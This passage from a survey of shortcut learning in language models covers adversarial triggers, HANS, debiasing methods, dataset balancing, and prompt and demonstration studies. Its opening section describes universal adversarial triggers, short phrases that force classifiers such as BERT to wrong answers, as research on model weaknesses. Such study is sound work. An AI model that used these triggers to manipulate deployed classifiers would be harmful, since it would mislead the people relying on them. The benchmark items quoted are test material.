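"Nobody" is a somewhat unfair test because a person might also read it as a denial of the sentence. "Championship" is better evidence because it denies nothing, yet adding it still brought all three models below 1% accuracy. Wallace and colleagues also chose words without the search, by taking those with a high PMI for contradiction in SNLI. With "tv" added, Decomposable Attention got only 1.45% of the entailment pairs right. These models had learned to rely on the artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found in the data.

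Triggers were much less effective on contradiction pairs, where they lowered average accuracy by only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models answer "entailment" only when word overlap is high. A fixed word can't raise the overlap of every pair, so searching for triggers is likely to miss the overlap rule.

On SQuAD, the triggers included a false answer. One trigger containing "new york" made BiDAF answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. When the researchers cut each question down to "where?", the rate rose to 100%, as we would expect from a system that mainly looks for the right type of phrase. But word associations in the data explained the SQuAD triggers less well than the SNLI ones.

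Many triggers are gibberish, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which made a sentiment model classify most positive reviews as negative. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can catch such strings and looks for more natural ones. Gibberish triggers are still evidence of what a model has learned, even though being easy to detect makes them less useful in an attack.

### What the different scores measure

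The error rates from these methods are not comparable, even for models trained on similar data. BERT misclassified 45.7% of the pairs with revised premises, workers fooled a larger BERT with 18.3% of their hypotheses, and the trigger word "nobody" made Decomposable Attention misclassify nearly all entailment pairs. HANS measures whether a model relies on one particular cue. Contrast sets measure how often it fails close to the boundary where the right answer changes, and CheckList measures how often it fails at a basic skill. Adversarial collection and trigger searches are designed to find the worst case, so one successful attack is weak evidence of how often the model fails in normal use.

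These methods also provide different parts of the evidence for a shortcut. Of the three conditions in the opening section, an invariance test can check the second, that changing the cue alone changes the response. An edited pair can check the third, that changing the meaning alone does not. For the SNLI triggers, there is also evidence of the first, because word counts link them to the label in the training data. An ANLI error alone establishes none of these conditions, since the worker can only guess why the model was wrong. It can suggest a cue nobody had considered, but confirming that the model relies on that cue requires a further test built around it, like HANS.

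## Since 2019: training the heuristics away, and the effect of larger models

Once a test such as HANS has exposed a shortcut, researchers can try to remove it by adding training examples on which the cue fails, or by changing the training procedure so that the model gains less from using the cue. Larger models and longer training also reduce reliance on overlap, even without such methods.

### Adding counterexamples

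McCoy and colleagues retrained their models with 30,000 added HANS-like examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI, from the same thirty templates as the test. To find out whether BERT had learned more than the templates, they repeated the experiment but left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT did well on some of the missing types, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". But it got 0% right on passives where "entailment" was correct, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which entails "The actor advised the lawyer". The added data still contained passives with the opposite label, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

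The retrained BERT also did better on a separate test of comparisons, which asks, for example, whether a cat being no nastier than a dog means the dog is no nastier than the cat. The gain was large for short sentences and modest for long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, but DA's fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, probably because DA ignores word order, so many of the added examples gave it identical inputs with conflicting labels.

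Min and colleagues' subject-object swaps brought much of the benefit with far fewer examples. One swap pairs "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labelled as non-entailment. Adding 1,215 swaps raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. On simple swaps of subject and object, BERT's accuracy reached 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405.

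The gains also carried over to prepositional phrases, where accuracy rose from 41% to 89%. Accuracy on the subsequence pairs improved much less overall. Even when the added data consisted of passive sentences, accuracy on the passive pairs in HANS was only 1%. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not help either, so BERT apparently needed examples in which word order changes the meaning in a consistent way.

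The swaps made BERT less accurate on HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer. Some of the new labels were also wrong. For instance, if the buyer met the seller, then the seller met the buyer.

### Training against a biased model

A method called product of experts leaves the data alone. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, applied it to inference and question answering in three steps:

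1. Train a simple "biased" model that sees only the cue. For HANS, its inputs were whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, whether they form an unbroken run there, what share of them occur there, and two measures of how similar the words of the two sentences are.
2. Freeze the biased model and train the main model together with it. For each example, add the two models' log-probabilities, turn the sums back into probabilities, and measure the error of this combined answer. Update only the main model.
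3. Discard the biased model and use the main model alone at test time.

If b is the biased model's probabilities for the labels and p is the main model's, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the biased model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 whenever overlap is full, and the main model has learned nothing yet, so it gives each of the two labels 0.5. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 for "entailment" and 0.1 for "non-entailment". For "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", the right answer is "non-entailment", so the combined answer is off by 0.9. Training corrects the main model in proportion to that gap, so it makes a much smaller correction for a full-overlap pair where "entailment" is right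 and the gap is 0.1.

If nine in ten full-overlap pairs are entailments, the nine small corrections towards "entailment" (9 × 0.1) exactly cancel the one large correction away from it (0.9). In ordinary training, every correction would be 0.5, so the nine would outweigh the one. With the biased model in place, learning that overlap predicts entailment doesn't reduce the error any further, so the main model has to learn something that separates the exceptions from the rest.

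The mathematical case for multiplying the two predictions assumes that, for any given label, the cue is independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in one test by adding a second marker that showed when the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to subtract the biased model's expected answer from its own. When tested alone on examples where the cue carried no information, it gave the label suggested by the cue a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

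Their remedy was to let the main model learn a weight g(x) for the biased model on each example x:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The main model could then switch the biased model off by setting g(x) to zero, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this. On Jia and Liang's AddSent test, where a false sentence resembles the question, the full method raised a question-answering system's F1 from 42.5 to 51.8, while its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The AddSent gain makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because they chose the penalty's strength by looking at test results and designed the biased model around a known property of the false sentences.

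### Using a weak model to find the bias

Building a biased model of this kind requires knowing the cue in advance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, and trained it on MNLI in the ordinary way. They expected a model this small to learn mostly shortcuts. It scored 67% on MNLI and 0.4% on the non-entailment pairs in HANS.

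They then read the 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was most confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted "entailment" for a premise and hypothesis with at least five words in common, and in another 43% it had predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation. TinyBERT had learned the two best-known cues in MNLI without any guidance. The main model also learns most from these examples, for the reason given above.

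The table compares versions of BERT, using figures that Sanh and colleagues collected.

| Training method | HANS entailment pairs | HANS non-entailment pairs | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 26.7% | 84.5% |
| Product of experts, biased model given overlap features (Clark and colleagues) | 64.7% | 71.2% | 83.0% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT as biased model | 81.1% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
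| Mix of the previous method and ordinary training | 94.5% | 41.4% | 83.3% |

The non-entailment column alone makes these methods look far better than they are. Averaged over both halves of HANS, ordinary BERT scores 62.4% and the other three score between 67.9% and 68.8%. Much of the improvement on non-entailment pairs therefore comes from answering "non-entailment" more often, even when that is wrong. The methods differ mainly in how much more often they give that answer.

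Clark and colleagues got slightly better results with a simpler method than with their product of experts. They weighted each training example by 1 minus the probability that the biased model assigned to the right label, so examples where the cue pointed to the wrong label counted for more. With this method, BERT averaged 69.2% on HANS and reached 83.5% accuracy on MNLI. Reweighting fails when the biased model has similarly low confidence on nearly every example, because the weights are then almost equal.

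Both approaches also reduce the influence of examples that the biased model already gets right, which leaves the main model with less to learn from and may explain part of the drop in performance on MNLI. Both need some training examples where the shortcut fails. When Sanh and colleagues added an artificial cue that was right for nearly every training example, product of experts stopped working well because the biased model made few mistakes for the main model to learn from.

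### Searching for shortcuts before removing them

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, from August 2026, produces a list of named cues, whereas a weak model can reveal a bias without identifying it. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads small batches of MNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, for instance by checking whether the two sentences share more than two words.

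After a second model checked the programs and duplicates were removed, 172 of 625 candidates remained. UNMASK then tested which patterns predict a label, repeated the test on separate data, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. For each of these, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it reliably lowers the trained model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points. Removing the pattern of more than two shared words lowered the probability by 15 points on average. Because an edit often removed several patterns at once, this figure is an upper limit on the effect of this one pattern.

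In the last step, the confirmed patterns are used as inputs to a biased model for product-of-experts training. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS, averaged over three runs.

| Rule | BERT, ordinary | BERT, product of experts | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5% | 54.3% | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| Subsequence | 1.4% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 36.4% |
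| Constituent | 5.3% | 29.0% | 40.7% | 52.0% |

BERT lost only about one point on MNLI. Its overall HANS scores imply that accuracy on the entailment pairs fell from about 99% to 95%, a much smaller drop than in the earlier experiments. But the 54.3% has a standard deviation of 18.9 points, and the best of McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 ordinary runs reached 55% on the same pairs. The average probably did improve, although three runs are too few to say by how much. Both models clearly still used the subsequence rule.

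UNMASK's search mostly rediscovered known cues: word overlap, negation and the length of the hypothesis. This is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show how well UNMASK finds cues that nobody suspects. UNMASK also can't find cues that a short program can't express, such as topic or writing style.

No removal method was best on every task. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained models to detect toxic comments, a task in which mentions of some religious or ethnic groups are linked to the label "toxic". Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced data raised accuracy on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, a larger gain than product of experts gave. On inference, the same retraining lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make it more robust. They suggest that the inference cues are spread across all three labels in a way that a new final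 layer can't correct.

### Stating the rule in words

People can often describe a shortcut more easily than they can collect counterexamples to it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, published in September, put such descriptions into the training objective. They write one sentence stating the rule the model should follow and another stating a tempting but wrong one. Each training example then appears in three forms: alone, after the good rule, and after the bad rule. Training minimises

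L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the model's errors on the three forms, and λ and γ set how much the rules count. The minus sign means that training makes the right answer less likely when the bad rule comes first. At test time, the model sees neither rule.

In their clearest experiment, the training data fit two rules equally well. Each example has two numbers and an answer, such as 8, 12 and 10, and the answer is always both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. On a new input such as 17 and 5, the two rules give 19 and 3. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 used the first number in 65.3% of cases and the second in 34.7%. With the stated rules in training, it followed the intended rule 96.3% of the time when that rule used the first number and 100% when it used the second. Simply placing the intended rule before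 each training example gave only 54.2% and 51.6%.

The gains were smaller on a more realistic task. The model had to diagnose patients from written cases, some of which included an early suggestion from someone else. The suggestion was right in 70% of the training cases that had one and always wrong at test time. Accuracy on the misleading cases rose from 37.0% to 45.2%, but it was 68.2% on the same cases without a suggestion, so the suggestion still lowered accuracy substantially. Gao and colleagues did not test inference or word overlap. A sentence such as "shared words do not prove that the hypothesis follows" would fit their method, but these results don't show how well it would work.

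### What a debiased model still represents

A model that stops giving biased answers may still detect word overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal representation of a sentence pair as input. The probe had to predict whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

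Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how easily a probe can read something, since a probe can succeed by memorising many examples. They therefore used a measure called compression:

C = L_unif / L_online

L_unif is the number of bits needed to send all the correct labels for the probe's task when every label is treated as equally likely. L_online is the number needed when the receiver trains the probe on the labels already sent and uses it to predict the next ones. The sooner the probe learns the task, the lower L_online is and the higher C is.

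For BERT, compression was 1.9 before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. With eight debiasing procedures, including several forms of product of experts, it was between 3.6 and 4.9. All eight also raised accuracy on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, from 38.9% to between 53.2% and 75.3%. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one procedure, overlap became even easier to read. On SNLI, however, two of seven procedures lowered compression while still improving HANS scores.

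A model must recognise full overlap before it can treat it with caution, so this need not mean that debiasing failed. Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that BERT needs its word-matching heads to do well on HANS supports this reading. The training method may also encourage the model to recognise overlap, because a main model trained alongside a biased one has to compensate for the biased model's errors, which is easier if it can detect the cue. Retaining this ability is probably harmless for overlap, which is relevant to entailment. It matters more for a cue that a model should not use at all, because later training on new data could easily make the model rely on it again.

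### Why balancing the data has limits

Another approach is to build a dataset in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this standard a competency problem. With two labels y, this means that p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

They model the people who write examples as samplers with a slight preference. A writer thinks of an example at random, and if it combines the word "amazing" with a negative label, rejects it with probability r and thinks of another. For every positive example with "amazing" that survives, 1 − r negative ones do, so the share of positive examples is

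p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2, that share is about 0.556 rather than 0.5. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't bring it closer to 0.5. It only makes the deviation easier to detect, which their statistical test shows:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without bias, and n the number of times the word occurs. For p̂ = 0.556 and p₀ = 0.5, z is 1.1 when the word occurs 100 times, which could easily be chance, and 11 when it occurs 10,000 times.

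On SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 and a strict threshold to allow for testing 28,000 words, the test flags many more words than the PMI analysis described earlier. The words with the highest z for "neutral" are "for" and "to", which are only slightly more common in neutral examples but occur very often. Models seem to pick up these weak links too. Given only a single word as input, a model trained on SNLI gave the associated label 8 to 15 points more probability for words with high z than for words with low z. Such inputs are very unusual, so the effect on normal sentences may be smaller.

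Balancing every word would be a large job, and it would not remove word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that it would not even remove the shortcuts based on words, because stronger models exploit ever smaller correlations and combinations of features. For example, a set of reviews might contain "good" and "not bad" as positive examples, and "bad" and "not good" as negative ones. Each of the three words appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, yet "not bad" always predicts a positive one. Balancing phrases too would require as many negative as positive reviews containing "not bad", which would start to remove the meaning the model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also warn that full balancing would discard common sense and world knowledge. They favour richer contexts,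 models that can decline to answer, and less reliance on fine-tuning with large datasets.

### Larger models and longer training

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) asked how much of models' reliance on word overlap disappears without debiasing. They define a model's HEUR score as its accuracy on high-overlap examples where the overlap rule gives the right answer, minus its accuracy on those where the rule gives the wrong answer. A model that always follows the rule scores 100, and one that is equally accurate on both kinds scores 0.

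They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The table gives the median of six runs after one pass and after six passes through the training data.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | Rule right | Rule wrong | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
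| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 |

MNLI accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points between the first and sixth pass, so an ordinary test would have shown almost none of this change. After six passes, RoBERTa-large did better on the hard pairs than any debiased BERT described above and lost almost no accuracy on the easy ones. Bandel and colleagues reasonably recommend comparing new debiasing methods with large, fully trained models.

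A low HEUR score doesn't always mean that a model understands the sentences. BERT-base's score fell by 75 points, but its average over the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%. It had gone from always answering "entailment" to something close to guessing. RoBERTa-base made real progress, with its average rising from about 55% to 87%.

The improvement also depends on the task. For models trained on the Quora question pairs and tested on PAWS, the lowest HEUR score was 51.7, and the best model was right on only 42.0% of the pairs where the rule fails. For reading comprehension, Bandel and colleagues had workers rewrite 365 questions to use more of the passage's words, and models had to predict whether the passage answered them. The larger of two models relied less on overlap (HEUR 18.1 compared with 37.1), but more training made almost no difference. Within HANS, the results cover only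 one of the three rules. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, the ordinary RoBERTa did well on lexical overlap but got about 70% of the subsequence pairs wrong.

One explanation, which Bandel and colleagues credit to Tu and colleagues (2020), is that some models learn better from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. Tu and colleagues had found that larger models and longer fine-tuning help only marginally, whereas Bandel and colleagues found that both have large and fairly consistent effects on reliance on word overlap.

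To see whether this ability comes from pretraining, Bandel and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on 3,000 new sentences before fine-tuning. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the words better. The large BERT's perplexity was 4% lower than the small one's on common kinds of sentences and 15% lower on unusual ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%. Larger models therefore start with an advantage on rare kinds of sentences, and the exceptions to the overlap rule are rare in MNLI. This makes pretraining a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test whether the models that predict unusual sentences best also learn most from those exceptions.

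## 2021–2023: do models read their instructions?

Most of the models described so far had no written instructions and learned the task from labelled examples. Around 2020, researchers began describing the task in words by putting each example in a prompt, such as "Given [premise], should we assume that [hypothesis] is true?" Models then needed far fewer labelled examples, and many researchers assumed that prompts help models the way instructions help people. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, examining whether models take shortcuts with the instruction rather than with the input text.

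### Misleading and irrelevant prompts

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for inference, in five categories.

| Category | What the template adds to the two sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | A description of the inference task | [premise] Are we justified in saying that "[hypothesis]"? |
| Moderately misleading | A request for a related task | [premise] Are there lots of similar words in "[hypothesis]"? |
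| Extremely misleading | A request for an unrelated task | [premise] Is this a sports news? [hypothesis] |
| Irrelevant | A remark about something else | [premise] If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "[hypothesis]"? |
| Empty | Nothing | [premise] [hypothesis] |

The templates, combined with 13 sets of answer words such as "yes" and "no", gave over 390 prompts. The main test was RTE, a collection of inference pairs with two labels. The models ranged from ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. T5, a general-purpose text model, and T0, a version of T5 with instruction tuning on more than 60 datasets, were between them in size. T0 wasn't trained on any inference datasets, so the task was new to it. T0++ is a T0 model trained on even more datasets.

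Most of the models were fine-tuned on a few labelled examples, all in the same template, while GPT-3 was given its examples in the prompt. In the table, "yes" means a model did significantly better with instructive templates than with templates from the category being compared.

| Model | Labelled examples | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
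| ALBERT | 4–256 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T0 (3 billion parameters) | 4–256 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T0++ | 16 | yes | no | no | yes |
| GPT-3 | 16 | no | no | no | yes |
| T0 (3 billion) | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| T0 (11 billion) | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| T0++ | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Once they had labelled examples, the models learned as fast with an irrelevant remark about soup stock as with a correct instruction. This is weaker evidence that they ignore instructions than it may seem, because the examples have inference labels whichever template is used. The labels therefore contradict a misleading instruction and make up for a missing one. A person who saw 32 such answers to "Is this a sports news?" would also work out that the real question was something else.

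The results without examples are a cleaner test of whether a model reads its prompt. Most of the models scored barely above chance without examples, so their results are uninformative, but the T0 models could do the task. Only T0++ did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other kind. Even so, it scored 78% both with "Is that grammatically correct?" and with "Are we justified in saying". RTE's sentences are all grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

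The answer words mattered more than the template. Swapping them, so that "no" meant entailment and "yes" meant non-entailment, lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 points with its best instructive template and 32 examples. T0 also learned much faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a correct instruction with "cat" and "dog". It makes sense for a model to struggle with reversed answers, but models also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", which fit the task about as well as "yes" and "no".

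The models did not simply ignore their prompts, because then all five categories would have given the same results. Webson and Pavlick also considered whether the models relied on the familiar inference shortcuts, which would make the instructions irrelevant. They thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, since the models did reasonably well on HANS without training on it. Within each comparison, the models saw the same training examples with every template, so shortcuts in the examples alone can't explain why some templates worked better than others.

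### What people do with a bad instruction

All of this assumes that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this assumption with online workers. Each worker began with a single test question and got no feedback, so nobody could learn the task from earlier answers. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentence pairs on which the question in the prompt and the inference question have opposite answers, so an answer shows which question the reader was answering.

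In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The prompt asks whether the passage has lots of words in common with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is "yes", while the answer to the inference question is "no". This item is a flawed test because a model that attempted inference with the lexical overlap rule would also say "yes" and would seem to have followed the prompt. The other misleading prompts, such as those about topics or grammar, are less open to this confusion.

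With irrelevant prompts, people performed much like the models. One template inserts a complaint about inflections in Middle English between the two sentences. People gave the correct inference answer 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned version of T5), 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. People apparently assume the task is inference by default when they see two sentences, an odd remark and a choice between "yes" and "no".

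People and models responded differently to misleading prompts. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question every time, so they scored 0% on inference. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60% on inference, and T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%. Across all the misleading prompts, T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge inference whatever the prompt asked, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern, though its results varied widely between prompts. Each misleading prompt had only five sentence pairs, so the scores for single prompts are rough.

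This comparison changes which of the earlier results count as failures. Good performance with an irrelevant prompt no longer counts as a failure, because a sensible reader would also ignore the prompt and guess the intended task. T0++ scored 72% on RTE with the Middle English template, a result Webson and Pavlick had found hard to imagine from a person, but it now looks ordinary. Its 78% with the grammar question is still a failure, because the request in the prompt was clear and the model didn't follow it. The human study covers only prompts without examples, so it doesn't show how fast a person would learn from examples paired with a misleading instruction. People may also be unusually likely to guess that the task is inference, and they might guess less well with another task.

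### Examples with the wrong labels

A prompt can also convey a task through worked examples, or demonstrations. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from demonstrations in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given k demonstrations, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, the model answers a new input x with the label y that has the highest probability

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

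In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct label in each demonstration with a random one, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models of up to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations, and computed each model's answers in two ways.

Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. With the method in the formula above, using random English words as the labels lowered them by 5 to 16. Giving only texts or only labels, rather than pairs, worked about as badly as giving no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model what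 kinds of text and answer to expect, and that the ability to do the task comes from pretraining. They suspected that the same is true of written instructions.

Random labels contain no rule, though, so a model loses nothing by relying on what it already knows. A better test is to reverse every label, which gives the model a consistent rule that contradicts the usual one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) did this with 16 demonstrations per label and left the test labels unchanged, so a model following the reversed rule would score far below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained model from OpenAI, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

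The averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* is a reply to Min and colleagues that fits a straight line to each dataset's results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

where s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. Across 17 datasets, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports an average slope β₁ of about 0.31 in its main set-up, or 31 points between all labels wrong and all labels right. On a hate-speech dataset, the difference was about 80 points for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The slope was lowest on tasks where the model did little better than chance even with correct labels. In those cases, a model may seem indifferent to the labels only because it can't learn the task from examples at all.

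Instruction tuning made PaLM, a Google model, better at learning from meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed ones. With every label reversed, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning strengthens the ability to learn from examples, but strengthens reliance on the labels' normal meanings even more. Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned too. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restores the ability to follow reversed ones.

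Newer small models also have trouble with reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly when the demonstration labels were correct and 47.4% when they were reversed. If it had fully adopted the reversed labels, it would have scored about 7%, so it followed neither labeling consistently. Krishna Kumar also reports that no model ever "overrode" the usual meaning of the labels, but this measure counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it is always zero.

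More demonstrations might have made the model switch completely to the reversed labels. It lost only 5 to 10 points with one reversed example but more than 40 with eight, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that a model adopts reversed sentiment labels after enough examples. It isn't obvious that a model should do so, because Krishna Kumar's prompts also contained an ordinary instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative. A model that ignored the reversed examples would have been following that instruction.

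Models can also rely on the labels too much. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families eight short animal descriptions labelled "cat" or "dog". Random labels again did little harm. But when all eight labels were "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these descriptions fell from 86% with balanced labels to 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%.

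A person who saw eight "cat" labels in a row might also conclude that "cat" is always the expected answer, so this need not be an error. But it does show that the models take their set of possible answers from the demonstrations, as Min and colleagues had found, even when that set excludes the right one. In one of the Llama models, Liu could still read the correct answer, "dog", from the middle layers almost every time, but the last few layers replaced it with "cat". These models had not been instruction-tuned, and one chat model did much better when given the same task in its usual chat format.

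### Instruction tuning without the instructions

If models use only part of a prompt, they may also learn only part of what instruction tuning is meant to teach. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on a large collection of tasks and tested it on 119 new ones. Each task normally comes with a written definition and a few examples. In one version of the training, they cut the definitions down to the list of possible answers. For a task that involves choosing which of two sentences makes a short story implausible, only "Label: 1. Label: 2." remained. For tasks that require free text, they removed the definitions entirely.

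The model did almost as well with these stripped definitions as with the full ones. In another version, the definitions were complete but the examples had wrong answers in the right format. Training on these examples made little difference as long as the model saw no more than 50 cases of each task, but using them at test time lowered its scores, mainly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the examples help show which relation is meant.

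Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with random guessing among the valid labels. On classification tasks, the untuned model was right 12.8% of the time, mostly because only 27% of its answers were valid labels. After training on one example per task, the model gave a valid label 97% of the time and the correct one 43% of the time, about the same as random guessing (42.6%). With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, so the model eventually learned something beyond the format.

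Because 43% and 42.6% are so close, learning the format could account for nearly all of the early gain. The tuned model wasn't necessarily guessing, though, since two methods can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Even the gain from learning the format requires reading part of the instruction, because the valid labels differ from task to task and the model has to find them in its prompt. The model with stripped definitions also had two correct examples of each new task, from which it could infer much of what was missing.

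Examples can make up for a bad definition surprisingly well. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained larger T5 models on the same collection, then gave them the definition of a different, randomly chosen task. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Right definition | Wrong definition | Right definition, two examples | Wrong definition, two examples |
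|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 40.1% | 1.2% | 46.6% | 28.3% |
| Deciding whether a question is answerable | 49.8% | 2.4% | 63.6% | 53.3% |
| Word analogies | 19.7% | 1.8% | 51.8% | 38.2% |

Without examples, a wrong definition ruined the results, so these models did use their definitions. This seems to conflict with T0's good performance on misleading prompts, but Webson and Pavlick compared only the probabilities of fixed answer words, usually "yes" and "no", so the form of the answer never changed. The definition of another task often calls for a different form of answer, and an answer in that form would be wrong whatever the model understood. Both results would follow if models pick up the form of the answer from the instruction more reliably than they pick up the task.

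In one task studied by Kung and Peng, the model had to decide what a number refers to, choosing from labels such as "YEAR", "AGE" and "REFERENCE". The full definition of the task uses the word "reference" eight times and the other labels at most once each. The model trained on full definitions answered "REFERENCE" in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for the one trained on stripped definitions. Kung and Peng suspect that the model picked the word because the definition repeats it. That would be a word-matching shortcut based on the instruction itself, but they did not test this by changing the number of repetitions.

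Training on conversational instructions made the definition matter more. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained on instructions and responses written by an OpenAI model. They included one example in each test prompt and scored free-text answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

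| Model | Classification, full definition | Classification, labels only | Free text, full definition | Free text, no definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, trained on the task collection | 59.2% | 56.6% | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca, without that training | 45.1% | 41.7% | 44.4 | 34.8 |

The LLaMA model was trained and tested with the same kind of definition, so it could adapt to having less information. Alpaca could not, and its score on free-text tasks fell by 9.6 points. It lost much less on classification, as expected, because the stripped definitions still listed the labels.

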